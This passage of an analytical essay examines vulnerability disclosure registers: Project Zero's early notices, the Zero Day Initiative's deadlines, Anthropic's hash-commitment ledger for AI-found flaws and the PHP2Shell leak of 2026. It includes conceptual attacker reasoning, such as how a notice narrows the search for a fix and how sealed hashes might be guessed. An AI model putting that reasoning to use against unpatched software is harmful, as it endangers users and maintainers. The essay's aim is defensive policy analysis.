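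The list does not seem to have put enough pressure on vendors by itself. In August 2010, after publishing it for four years, the Zero Day Initiative added a six-month deadline (Prince, 2010, *HP Changes TippingPoint ZDI Disclosure Policy*). Some vendors had become too comfortable with having no deadline, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet*. The following year the Initiative published a paragraph on each of 22 flaws that still had no patch. Ullrich, in *Tippingpoint Releases Details on Unpatched Bugs*, thought a paragraph was usually too little to build an attack from but might help someone else find the flaw.

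The deadline is now 120 days. The Initiative shortened it after studying its own records of reports and patches, and its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* credits the change with helping to reduce the time vendors take. If a vendor misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory advising users how to protect themselves. Its *Disclosure Policy* also provides for a public summary of its correspondence with a vendor that will not patch a flaw. Project Zero's page has no comparable record of why a fix is late.

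In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories* listed 697 flaws awaiting publication, several times as many as Project Zero's page. The entries now contain more than they did in 2006. One from August names e2fsprogs, a set of tools for Linux file systems, credits the finder by a nickname, and gives a report date of 12 August and a deadline of 10 December. It also gives a CVSS score of 7.8 and the codes behind it, which show that the attack works locally, needs no account and requires the victim to do something.

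The vendor column effectively names the product for a small project like e2fsprogs, but not for Apple or Microsoft. For large vendors, the Initiative therefore publishes less than Project Zero about where a flaw is and more about what an attacker could do with it. A phone maker that wants to prepare for a supplier's fix would probably prefer Project Zero's version, since it can't use the severity without the product's name.

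### Vendors with nobody downstream

Willis concedes that early notices have a drawback for some vendors. If a vendor delivers its own software directly to users, no other company needs to prepare. The notice then brings "unwelcome noise and attention" to a flaw that only the vendor can fix. Customers may ask about it, and the vendor can tell them little without revealing details of the flaw.

Willis replies that such vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports, and that a simple rule applied to everyone is worth some inconvenience to a few. He adds that by 2025 the existence of a vulnerability should neither surprise nor alarm anyone.

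The first part of this reply now looks weaker, because the vendors that Willis described as a minority may have become the majority, at least on this page. On 3 November 2026, Apple accounted for 33 of the 44 open rows, and 30 of those concerned its image-handling software, which Apple builds into its own devices and updates itself. Across all three tables, Apple and Samsung's mobile division, which also supplies its own phones, had 56 of the 107 rows.

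The argument for a uniform rule does not depend on those numbers. Without one, Project Zero would have to decide for each report whether anyone builds on the product, and it might overlook the small companies the notices are meant to reach. Notices about Apple also serve the second purpose, because the public can see when a fix is overdue even if nobody else has to prepare for it. But that argument, about holding vendors to account, would apply equally to a later notice or one that named only the vendor.

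Volunteer projects have a different complaint. Many companies use FFmpeg downstream, so early notice of its flaws should be most useful there, but its maintainers objected when Big Sleep reported a flaw in its decoder for a LucasArts video format. The flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game. The maintainers called the report "CVE slop" and questioned whether a company as large as Google should search volunteers' code for flaws without providing fixes, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. The article links their frustration to the public notice after a week and the 90-day deadline, which applies even without a patch.

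Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg maintainer, wrote to the project's mailing list in August that a continuous stream of security issues, now including Big Sleep's AI-generated reports, was one reason for the delay of version 8.0. The notices probably accounted for little of this work, since the volunteers would have had to deal with the same reports in private. Still, a notice starts a public countdown to a deadline the volunteers never agreed to, and the companies that benefit from the warning do not have to help with the fix.

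### No published results

Willis called the notices a trial, promised to monitor their effects closely and looked forward to sharing the findings. More than 15 months later, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* made it regular practice to publish a notice with the vendor, product and report date of every flaw soon after reporting it. Silvanovich's explanation of that policy gives no results from the trial. It describes feedback, mainly about deadlines, from the vendors that receive the most reports, but none from the downstream companies the notices were meant to help.

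Project Zero therefore appears to have kept the notices without showing that they shortened the upstream patch gap. To find out whether they did, someone would have to ask phone makers and other downstream companies whether they read the page, what they did after seeing a notice, and when they shipped their own updates. Readers cannot get those answers from the page while most of its closed rows have no date for the first protected device.

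## The case for sealing every finding with a hash and revealing it later

Attackers can learn from Project Zero's notices which product has an unfixed flaw, while a finished advisory may appear months after the discovery or not at all. Anthropic designed its ledger to publish only a hash commitment for each finding at first, so that the public record starts early without naming the product.

The company first tried this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe only a few of the potential vulnerabilities found so far, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For several of the others, including attacks on web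 browsers and a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, they printed hashes of the documents they were holding back and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

On 22 May Anthropic turned the practice into a standing register. Without sealed entries, the public has to take a lab's word when it announces thousands of secret flaws. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called it a "big problem" that the company withheld details and just said "trust us". With a sealed entry, the public still has to wait for the evidence, but the lab can't rewrite it in the meantime. A dated seal could also settle an argument over rediscovery, because if another team reported the same flaw while Anthropic's entry was still sealed, Anthropic could later show that it had already found it.

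A sealed entry would not help the phone maker in the picture-library example, because the company could not tell that the entry concerned a library it uses. Sealing is meant to hold the lab to account, and a register could combine it with either of the other approaches.

### From a sealed file to a finding card

Anthropic begins by writing the details of a finding into a small file in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value. The file has 15 fields:

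- the finding's identifier, the project, a title and the type of flaw;
- the date of discovery and the time when Anthropic created the record;
- the version of the code that Claude examined, and the fault's location in it;
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw;
- Claude's severity rating and the outside security firm's;
- a hash of the proof of concept, meaning the file or program that demonstrates the flaw;
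- a version number for the format itself.

Anthropic enters "null" for any value it does not know or chooses not to commit to. It then sorts the fields alphabetically and removes the spaces between them, so that the same facts always produce the same text. SHA-3-512, a public standard, turns that text into the hash, a 512-bit number usually written as 128 hexadecimal digits.

The public sees more of the entry as the finding moves along:

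| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the finding | The hash and the commitment date |
| After the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a finding card |

Anthropic does not show the date of the report at the middle stage, so outsiders cannot work out exactly when a sealed entry is due to open.

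The finding card gives the severity ratings from Claude, the security firm and the maintainer, where they exist. It also has a timeline with the dates of the report, the maintainer's answer and the patch. Most of the card is Anthropic's analysis of the flaw, sometimes followed by the code change that fixed it. The card ends with the hash and the file from which Anthropic computed it.

To check the card, a reader downloads the file, runs it through any SHA-3-512 program and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. To check the timing, the reader also needs a copy of the ledger from before the reveal that contains the whole hash, since a lab could otherwise write the file and the hash at the same time. A screenshot of the dashboard's short list is poor evidence because it shows only the first 12 digits of each hash. A dishonest lab could produce two different files whose hashes share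 those digits after roughly 20 million attempts, which would take an ordinary computer seconds.

### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic finds the fault in the picture library at line 212 and seals a record with just two fields:

`{"line":212,"project":"piclib"}`

SHA-3-512 has too many steps to do by hand, so this example uses a much simpler fingerprint. Computers store every character as a number: the opening bracket is 123, a quotation mark is 34, and the digit 2 is 50. Multiply each character's number by its position in the text, then add up the results. For the 31 characters of this record, the sum is

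1 × 123 + 2 × 34 + 3 × 108 + … + 31 × 125 = 42,380.

The lab publishes 42,380 and keeps the record secret. Months later it publishes the record, and a reader repeats the sum and gets the same total. If the lab had changed the line number to 213 in the meantime, the eleventh character's value would have risen from 50 to 51 and the total would have been 42,391. A stray space would also break the match, so Anthropic fixes the order and spacing of the fields.

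A commitment must be *binding*, so that the lab cannot seal one text and later reveal another, and *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the text from the fingerprint. The simple sum is not binding. A record that gives the line as 131 also adds up to 42,380, so a dishonest lab could seal one line number and reveal the other. With SHA-3-512, changing one character unpredictably alters about half of the 512 bits. Finding two texts with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by the best general method, far more than all the world's computers could make, so Anthropic's commitments are binding in practice.

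### Could someone guess the sealed text?

To keep findings hidden, Carlini and colleagues relied on the fact that nobody knows how to work backwards from a SHA-3 hash to the text. But if the text is predictable, an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Someone who suspected the picture library could hash the two-field record with every possible line number almost instantly, even if the lab had used SHA-3-512.

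Anthropic's files are harder to guess, but some contain little. *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), Anthropic's card for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, includes a sealed file in which seven of the 15 fields are null. The file has no description, location or technical details. Of the other eight fields, one is the format's version number, which is the same in the other files Anthropic has revealed, and two are severity ratings, which become public as soon as Anthropic reports the flaw.

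The creation time is precise to the second, but Anthropic seems to have created many records in one batch. The record in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZZY4987K · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) is one second older than the first one discussed, and records for two other projects followed within 77 seconds. Anyone who had seen one of these records could have narrowed the creation time of the rest to a few minutes.

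That leaves the project, the type of flaw, the identifier and the title. The identifier ends in eight characters, apparently drawn from a set of 32 digits and letters, which allows about 1.1 trillion combinations. Anthropic keeps the identifier secret until the reveal, which makes guessing much harder if the company chooses it at random. An attacker who focused on a single project and allowed for 120 possible creation times and 20 types of flaw would need up to 2.6 quadrillion hashes to test each guess at the title. At a billion hashes a second, that would take about a month.

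An attacker would also have to guess the title exactly. The title for the wolfSSL flaw is "eccsi universal signature forgery via r 0 s 0 missing s", which is cut off after 55 characters, as is the title of the record made a second earlier. An attacker who could produce such a string would already know most of what the file contains.

However, the identifier was not designed to protect the seal. Anthropic gives it to outsiders in its reports and asks people to quote it in correspondence, so a maintainer might put it in a public code comment. An attacker who knew the identifier and the project would need to try only 2,400 hashes per title and could test about 400,000 titles a second. An AI could write candidate titles for every suspicious function in the project. A match would show that Anthropic had recorded the same flaw, and often that a security firm had rated it, which would save the attacker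 some triage. The attack still looks unlikely to succeed because the wording must be so exact, and the chance is negligible for files with long descriptions.

Cryptographers usually guard against guessing by adding a salt, a random string that the committer seals and later reveals with the text. CommitProof, a small service for proving that someone had an idea by a certain date, adds 16 random characters to each text before hashing it, according to its *The Commit-Reveal Scheme*. Anthropic does not mention a salt in its description of the file, and the complete files on its finding cards have no field for one. Adding 32 random hexadecimal digits would multiply the number of possible texts by 2¹²⁸, so the seal would no longer depend on titles being hard to guess and maintainers keeping details private.

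A salt would not hide patterns in the ledger. Anthropic committed the two wolfSSL records in the same minute. If it had revealed only one, a reader might have suspected that other entries from that date also concerned wolfSSL. Large batches that mix many projects reduce this risk.

### What a matching hash proves

A match shows that the revealed file is the one the lab hashed, but not that the file was worth sealing. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". A match also does not show that the flaw is real, that an AI found it or that anyone told the maintainer. Stronger evidence that a flaw is real comes from other people, for instance when a maintainer releases a fix and publishes an advisory.

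The seal also covers less than a reader of a finding card may assume. The wolfSSL card has several paragraphs explaining how an attacker could forge a signature by setting two numbers to zero and describing the fix. None of these paragraphs is in the sealed file, and they could not all have been written by the commitment date of 5 April, because the card dates the fix to 7 May. The title in the file identifies the flaw fairly well, but the hash doesn't verify the rest of the explanation.

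Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) concerns a data-compression library, and its sealed file adds only one descriptive sentence to the title. The sealed file in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* (2026), about the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, gives the exact lines of code and five steps for triggering the flaw. If Anthropic put that much detail in every sealed file, a matching hash would confirm much more.

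Even the OpenSSL file has null in the fields for the code version and the proof of concept. So do Anthropic's *ANT-2026-45SRWS4Q · bearssl* (2026), on another encryption library, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6SNS6KMP · gitoxidelabs/gitoxide* (2026), on a tool for managing source code. For all five of these findings, the hash is not evidence that Anthropic had a working demonstration.

The dates are a bigger weakness. The cards for the five findings give these, all in 2026:

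| Project | Null fields, out of 15 | Fix released | Hash committed | Finding revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | 7 | 7 May | 5 April | 20 May |
| gitoxide | 5 | 24 April | 8 May | 20 May |
| c-blosc2 | 6 | 27 March | 9 April | 17 August |
| BearSSL | 3 | 6 April | 28 May | 17 August |
| OpenSSL | 2 | 8 June | 28 May | 17 August |

In three of the five cases, Anthropic committed the hash after the fix came out. For BearSSL, the delay was 52 days. Those hashes cannot prove that Anthropic knew of the flaws while they were still secret. The timelines suggest that it did, because they date Anthropic's reports to the day of the fix or earlier.

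The wolfSSL hash is dated before the fix, but Anthropic lists the finding as revealed on 20 May, two days before the ledger opened. The public therefore could not see the hash in the ledger while the finding's text was still secret.

The OpenSSL dates are in the order that the argument for sealing requires, with the commitment before the fix and the reveal ten weeks after it. But the commitment came six days after the ledger opened, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the ledger was not updated between its opening and late August. If so, this hash also became public only after the reveal date on its card.

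Some entries probably did work as intended. Anthropic committed the c-blosc2 hash in April and revealed the finding in August, so the hash could have been in the ledger from its first day. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) gives a commitment date of 17 May and a reveal date of 17 August for a second wolfSSL flaw, so that hash could also have been there from the first day. Anyone who saved the full ledger in May can check it for both hashes. If they are there, Anthropic had the texts almost three months before it revealed them.

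Anthropic has become more cautious about what its commitment dates prove. At launch, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described publishing a hash "as proof of possession" as soon as an outside firm had validated a finding. Anthropic also stated on the dashboard at the time that the hashes let outsiders prove that a finding existed and when it was committed. By November, Anthropic explained instead that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. This explanation is more accurate, but it means the date alone cannot show who found a flaw first.

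The discovery date inside a sealed file has the same limitation. The OpenSSL file gives 28 March, two months before the commitment. A matching hash shows that this date was in the file when Anthropic sealed it, but a lab can write any date it likes.

### The counts on 2 November 2026

The ledger is part of a dashboard on which Anthropic also counts findings at each stage. The update of 2 November 2026 covers findings from the previous twelve months:

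| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm judged to be real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic or a firm sent to the maintainer |
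| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings for which the maintainer released a fix after the report |
| Identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Hash commitments, including withdrawn and duplicate ones |

Not every group in these counts is part of the one before it, although the dashboard presents most of them as a funnel. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Some of the other 3,225 may be mistaken, so the 94% confirmation rate (6,009 of 6,376) cannot be applied to all the reports. That rate also reflects the firms' judgements, and a maintainer may later disagree.

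The 6,009 confirmed findings outnumber the 1,862 reviewed reports by more than 4,100. Some of the extra findings are flaws that Anthropic and the firms have not yet had time to report. Others must be duplicates, which Anthropic counts as confirmed even though the maintainer may have heard of the flaw from someone else.

Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports and patched 12%. A response can be just an email reply, and a patch counts even if the maintainer never replied. Neither number shows whether users have installed the patches. The identifiers outnumber the patches because one finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, and because a finding can get either before its patch is released.

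The ledger has 2,262 more entries than there are reports. Some are findings that Anthropic plans to report, and others are entries it has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. More than 30,000 of the candidates Claude flagged have no entry, so Anthropic has sealed fewer than one in five. That makes sense if the ledger is meant to track reports, because most raw candidates may be worthless. But it also means that a real flaw can wait months for triage with no record in the ledger.

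Outsiders cannot tell whether the 7,349 entries include every finding that Anthropic has confirmed or reported. If Anthropic left out 50 reports because, say, a maintainer had complained about them, every remaining hash would still match its file.

### Withdrawals, duplicates and corrections

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from the ledger. When it drops a finding, it marks the entry. How much the public can see depends on whether the finding had already been revealed.

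An entry becomes *withdrawn* if Anthropic retracts the finding, if someone else already knew of the flaw, or if an edit to the details produced a new hash and so a new entry. It becomes a *duplicate* if the flaw is the same as another of Anthropic's own findings. Before the reveal, both kinds of entry show only the hash, the commitment date and the new label, and Anthropic also strikes through the withdrawn ones. After the reveal, a withdrawn finding usually keeps its full card, with the withdrawal date and reason. A revealed duplicate keeps its identifier and links to the other finding if that finding has an entry.

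Mistakes in a published entry stay visible too. If Anthropic lists the wrong advisory, it strikes the number through and leaves it on the page. If a patch date is wrong, it marks the correction on the card's timeline and moves the wrong date to a separate field in the ledger's data file. The name of a flaw's type may change without a mark, but the sealed file preserves the original. For instance, the gitoxide card now calls the flaw "command-injection", while the sealed file calls it "Remote Code Execution".

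Anthropic does take text down if it cancels a reveal after publication. It replaces the card with a page that has only the hash and the identifiers. Only readers who had already downloaded the file could then check it against the hash.

These rules make it hard to tidy up the record of published findings, but they are weaker for findings the public never gets to read. Suppose a lab seals 1,000 hunches, reveals the 100 that turn out to be right and withdraws the other 900. Every published file would match its hash, and the lab would look very accurate to anyone who read only the cards. The 900 struck-through entries would be a warning, but readers could not tell how many had been wrong, because an entry Anthropic replaced to correct a typo looks the same. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries by the August update. A short public reason for each withdrawal, such as "not a flaw" or "replaced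 by a new entry", would make that number much easier to interpret without identifying the target.

Withdrawals and duplicates also affect the dashboard's totals. The number of reports was lower in November than in October because Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated its others and stopped counting them. The hashes remained in the ledger.

### Logs and clocks outside the lab's control

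Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, shows how a register can rely less on its keeper's promises. The keeper of such a log hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash is left, which it signs and publishes. Any change to an old entry would change the top hash, and someone who kept an earlier top hash can check that the log has only grown since then. ATL Protocol, a small project, combines hashes of documents in the same way.

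The tree saves a lot of work in a very large log. With 7,349 entries, a reader would need only 13 hashes to verify that an entry is included. But Anthropic could do without a tree, because a list of that length is small enough to download and compare in full. It already publishes a checksum with each update, a SHA-3-512 hash of the data behind the page. Readers can use it to check whether anyone has altered a saved copy, but to find out whether an entry disappeared between two updates, they need to have saved both.

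The ledger has no dates from outside Anthropic. Anyone can easily supply one by recording the ledger's checksum in a place that Anthropic cannot edit, which creates an outside timestamp for every entry in that update. The day after the launch, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described the new dashboard on a public security mailing list and noted that it had up to 1,611 entries. If his message had included a checksum of the ledger's data, it would have shown that all the entries existed by that day. Anthropic could post each new checksum to such a list itself. CommitProof gets a similar result by storing its hashes on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to change.

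An outside timestamp still proves only that the text existed by a certain date, so it cannot reveal a finding that the lab left out. Certificate Transparency partly solves this problem because major browsers refuse most certificates that come without proof of logging, so a company that leaves its certificates out of the logs soon gets complaints from customers. Nobody refuses vulnerability reports that are missing from a ledger, but maintainers could run a similar check by asking for the hash of each report they receive and looking it up. That would expose a report that the lab had left out of its ledger, but not a finding that it had never reported to anyone.

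## Does a notice without details help attackers?

Project Zero argues that an early notice is almost useless to an attacker, because all complex software has flaws and attackers know it. But an attacker who reads that the picture library has an unfixed flaw learns that, out of the thousands of libraries they could search, this one contains a mistake that a skilled finder thought worth reporting. How much that helps depends on how far it narrows the search.

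### From a total to a working demonstration

The table lists what a register can reveal before a fix, from least to most useful to an attacker. The last column covers only the time before the deadline, because details may be published after that even if no fix exists.

| What the public learns | What an attacker gains | Who publishes it before the fix and the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A total | Confirmation that the finder's methods work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Trail of Bits |
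| A hash | A way to check a guess, if the sealed text is predictable | Anthropic |
| A severity | Nothing to search by itself | Anthropic, Zero Day Initiative, Big Sleep tracker |
| A vendor | Anything from one product to several hundred | Zero Day Initiative, Project Zero |
| A product | One body of code to search | Project Zero, Big Sleep tracker |
| A type of flaw | A pattern to look for in that code | None, though the Zero Day Initiative's severity codes give hints |
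| A location | A few lines to study | None |
| A working demonstration | Most of an attack | None |

Registers that publish only finished advisories reveal at most the total number of vulnerabilities before the fix. Anthropic's sealed entries include only information from the first three rows of the table, while Project Zero's notices include information down to the fifth. The main difference between the approaches is therefore whether they name the product.

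Some items in a notice help an attacker more when they appear together. A high severity rating is useless to an attacker who doesn't know which product it applies to, but if the notice also names the product, the attacker has a reason to search that product first. Publishing a hash alongside the name gives an attacker almost no extra help, and researchers have long published the two together. One commenter in *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, called Project Zero's notices a big-company version of this practice.

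### Watching the code for the fix

The same discussion contains the best argument against naming products. In an open-source project, a fix often appears in the public code before users can install it, but an attacker would normally have to spot it among routine changes. A commenter, "structural", argued that a notice makes this much easier in a small, stable project such as libpng, a widely used picture decoder. Libpng's main branch received 41 changes between 1 May and 29 July 2025, and at least 25 of them affected only things like documentation, releases and the build system. If Project Zero had announced a flaw in libpng on 1 May, an attacker would have had at most 16 changes to inspect in three months.

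To illustrate how much the notice helps an attacker, suppose the picture library also has 16 code changes in 90 days. All the other numbers here are invented. Without a notice, the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the 16 changes fixes a serious flaw. With a notice, that estimate rises to 80%. It stays below 100% because the maintainers may prepare the fix in private or miss the deadline.

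| | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one of the 16 changes is the fix | 10% | 80% |
| Chance for each change | 0.6% | 5% |
| Changes to read, on average, for each fix found | 160 | 20 |

With the notice, each change the attacker reads is eight times as likely to be a security fix. AI makes it easy to read the changes to every project, but notices would still reduce the time an attacker spends checking false alarms. Suppose the AI recognises every security fix and also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless changes. About one alarm in nine would be real without a notice, compared with about half with one.

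A notice helps attackers far less in a large project. If an attacker already expects 50 security fixes among 3,000 changes, one more report raises the expected number to 51 at most, and the chance that any given change is a security fix rises from 1.67% to at most 1.70%. Project Zero's claim that everybody already knows about such flaws is therefore convincing for a product like Android but weak for a small library. The argument about code changes also fails for products whose code is private. For example, outsiders can't see Apple's repairs to its image-handling software, the subject of most open rows on Project Zero's page.

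In the post that introduced the notices, Willis addressed the general worry by calling them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." Project Zero promised to withhold technical details and anything else that it believed would materially assist discovery. Willis's description of the notice is accurate, but the attacker that structural described combines the notice with the affected project's public code, which Project Zero cannot withhold.

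Maintainers could withhold the details by preparing fixes in private. One commenter, Structural, doubted that small projects could do this well, because they would need to test privately and then get the release through several layers of companies within a day or two. Another, woodruffw, had found it extremely difficult to keep a fix to an open-source component secret, because many people are involved and some fixes require changes to other public components first.

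The commenters also disagreed about whether users gain anything from such a notice. One said they could put a product exposed to the internet behind a firewall as soon as they saw a notice about it. Woodruffw wondered which services were open to the public but dispensable enough for their owners to do that.

Vague warnings can also hurt maintainers without helping any attacker. In March 2025 a popular blogger hinted at a problem in atop, a tool for monitoring Linux systems, and published the details a day later. According to a commenter called amiga386, people spent the time in between speculating and harassing the developers. Amiga386 feared that Project Zero's notices would lead strangers to question volunteers about every change for the full 90 days. Others thought the comparison was unfair to Project Zero.

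### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The argument from code changes depends on attackers waiting for a fix to appear. An attacker with a capable AI could instead search the named product for the flaw. A case from October 2026 suggests that this can work quickly.

PHP2Shell is the name for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. A developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), but nobody had found a practical way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix.

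AI made the repair urgent. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to Zorz. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The maintainers then prepared a coordinated release for 22 October. A PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy.

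On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a software distributor, that something was coming in PHP. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says the company found the flaw that night. It used its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

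Also on 17 October, somebody tried to attack a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. In a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, Amazon said the attacker was probably a criminal or spy and that it was unclear how they got the information.

The secret became widely known on 20 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC, with the wrong release time and a severity of 10.0 instead of 9.2, but without technical details. One person who posted them did not know about the embargo and wanted to warn people who update PHP on a four-week cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

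The PHP team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, and published a notice of its own. According to *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), the notice gave the product, the number of flaws, their severity and the release time, but not the nature of the flaws or the affected versions. The team could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

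At about 20:00 UTC on 20 October, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread, and the PHP Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. At 07:41 the next day, Chainguard released software with the fix, more than six hours early. Lorenc said other security companies had confirmed attacks. The board member replied that they had seen only probing and attempted attacks. The Foundation complained that anyone could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

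Hundreds of websites, some run by governments, went offline that Wednesday (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Many owners shut their sites before the patches came out (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). This partly answers woodruffw's question, since some owners preferred a few hours offline to the risk of a break-in. But they could plan around a release time, while Project Zero's notices give only the deadline, which may be months away.

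Many attacks followed, but most failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against the company's decoys by 28 October and confirmed that two had succeeded. Few real victims became publicly known. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. The security company Dream, also quoted by Tsai, described an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took over 25 servers, some of them in a US government-affiliated environment. These are probably two counts of the same campaign. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted.

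### What the hint was worth

Chainguard's night of searching is the closest thing to a test of how much a product's name helps an attacker. If Lorenc's account is right, the company knew roughly what a reader of Project Zero's page knows and had a working attack within days. Under Project Zero's rules, a notice naming PHP would have appeared by about 18 August, 64 days before the patch. An attacker as capable as Chainguard would have needed only a small part of that time.

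Lorenc was defending his decision to break the embargo, so he had a reason to stress how easy the search was. Chainguard also has specialists and tools that many attackers lack. A researcher's private warning that something was coming suggests an unusually serious flaw, while an ordinary notice may concern a minor one. PHP's security team had published 15 CVEs since July, so an entry with only the name "PHP" might not have stood out.

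The case can also support Project Zero's view. If a basic prompt was enough to find the flaw overnight, an attacker could have found it without a hint, and PHP is an obvious place to look. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same model on many products, with and without hints, and comparing the results.

The public leak is harder to interpret. The CVE numbers circulated for about five hours on 20 October before Calif's video came out. Neither Amazon's statement nor OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a study of another set of decoys, reports an attack attempt from those hours. OffSeq's first suspicious requests came at 21:57, about two hours after the video, though OffSeq is less sure that these were related to the flaws. Amazon saw several attackers from about 02:00 the next morning. This order suggests that the video helped attackers more than the bare numbers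 did, but five hours is too short to show that the numbers were harmless.

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the CVE numbers spread, so the numbers can't have caused it. Either somebody in the private group leaked the information or the attacker found the flaw independently. A leak would have come from the kind of private sharing that OpenAI prefers to public notices.

The patch came only 23 hours after the CVE numbers, so the case cannot show what happens when a product's name is public for weeks without a fix. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), mass activity began shortly after the patch was released, when attackers could study both the fix and the advisory. The small number of known victims does not prove that such a notice is harmless either. According to an explanation that Tsai cites, the attack worked much less reliably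 on busy servers than on test machines. A leak about a flaw that was easier to exploit could have done far more damage in the same 23 hours.

### Attack counts from before AI search

Two older studies measured attacks across many flaws rather than in a single case. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records of attacks on decoy computers to compare flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a patch revealed a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, but a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks at first.

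*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company to compare flaws whose finders had published everything at once with flaws that had gone through a more limited process. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same.

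Both studies suggest that detailed information changes when attackers strike, and that a patch provides such information. Neither measured the effect of a notice that gives only a product's name. In the years they covered, an attacker who knew only the name still needed weeks of skilled work to find the flaw. An AI can now do that searching, so even if the studies had found such notices harmless, that result might no longer hold.

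Researchers could get newer evidence from Project Zero's page by counting the flaws listed there that attackers exploited before a fix came out. They would need a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a notice, because attackers may target Apple and Android products just as often when no notice names them.

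## How long does secrecy about a reported flaw still protect users?

Withholding the details of a flaw protects users only until somebody else finds it. If an attacker notices the faulty line in the picture library on day 20, the finder's silence no longer protects the phone owners, and it keeps them from learning that they should switch off picture previews. How long a register should withhold details therefore depends largely on how often other people find the same flaws.

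### A simple model

If other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of r per day, the chance that at least one of them has found it within T days is 1 − e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. *SoK*, a 2026 study by Lbath, Suri and colleagues of how AI has changed vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. The estimate comes from a 2017 report by RAND, an American research institute, and corresponds to a rate of 0.00016 a day. A hypothetical 50% yearly chance of rediscovery would correspond to 0.0019 a day.

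| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% (invented) | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% |

At RAND's rate, a finder who keeps 1,000 flaws secret for 90 days can expect others to find 14 of them. At the higher rate, the finder can expect others to find 157 in 90 days, or 55 in 30 days.

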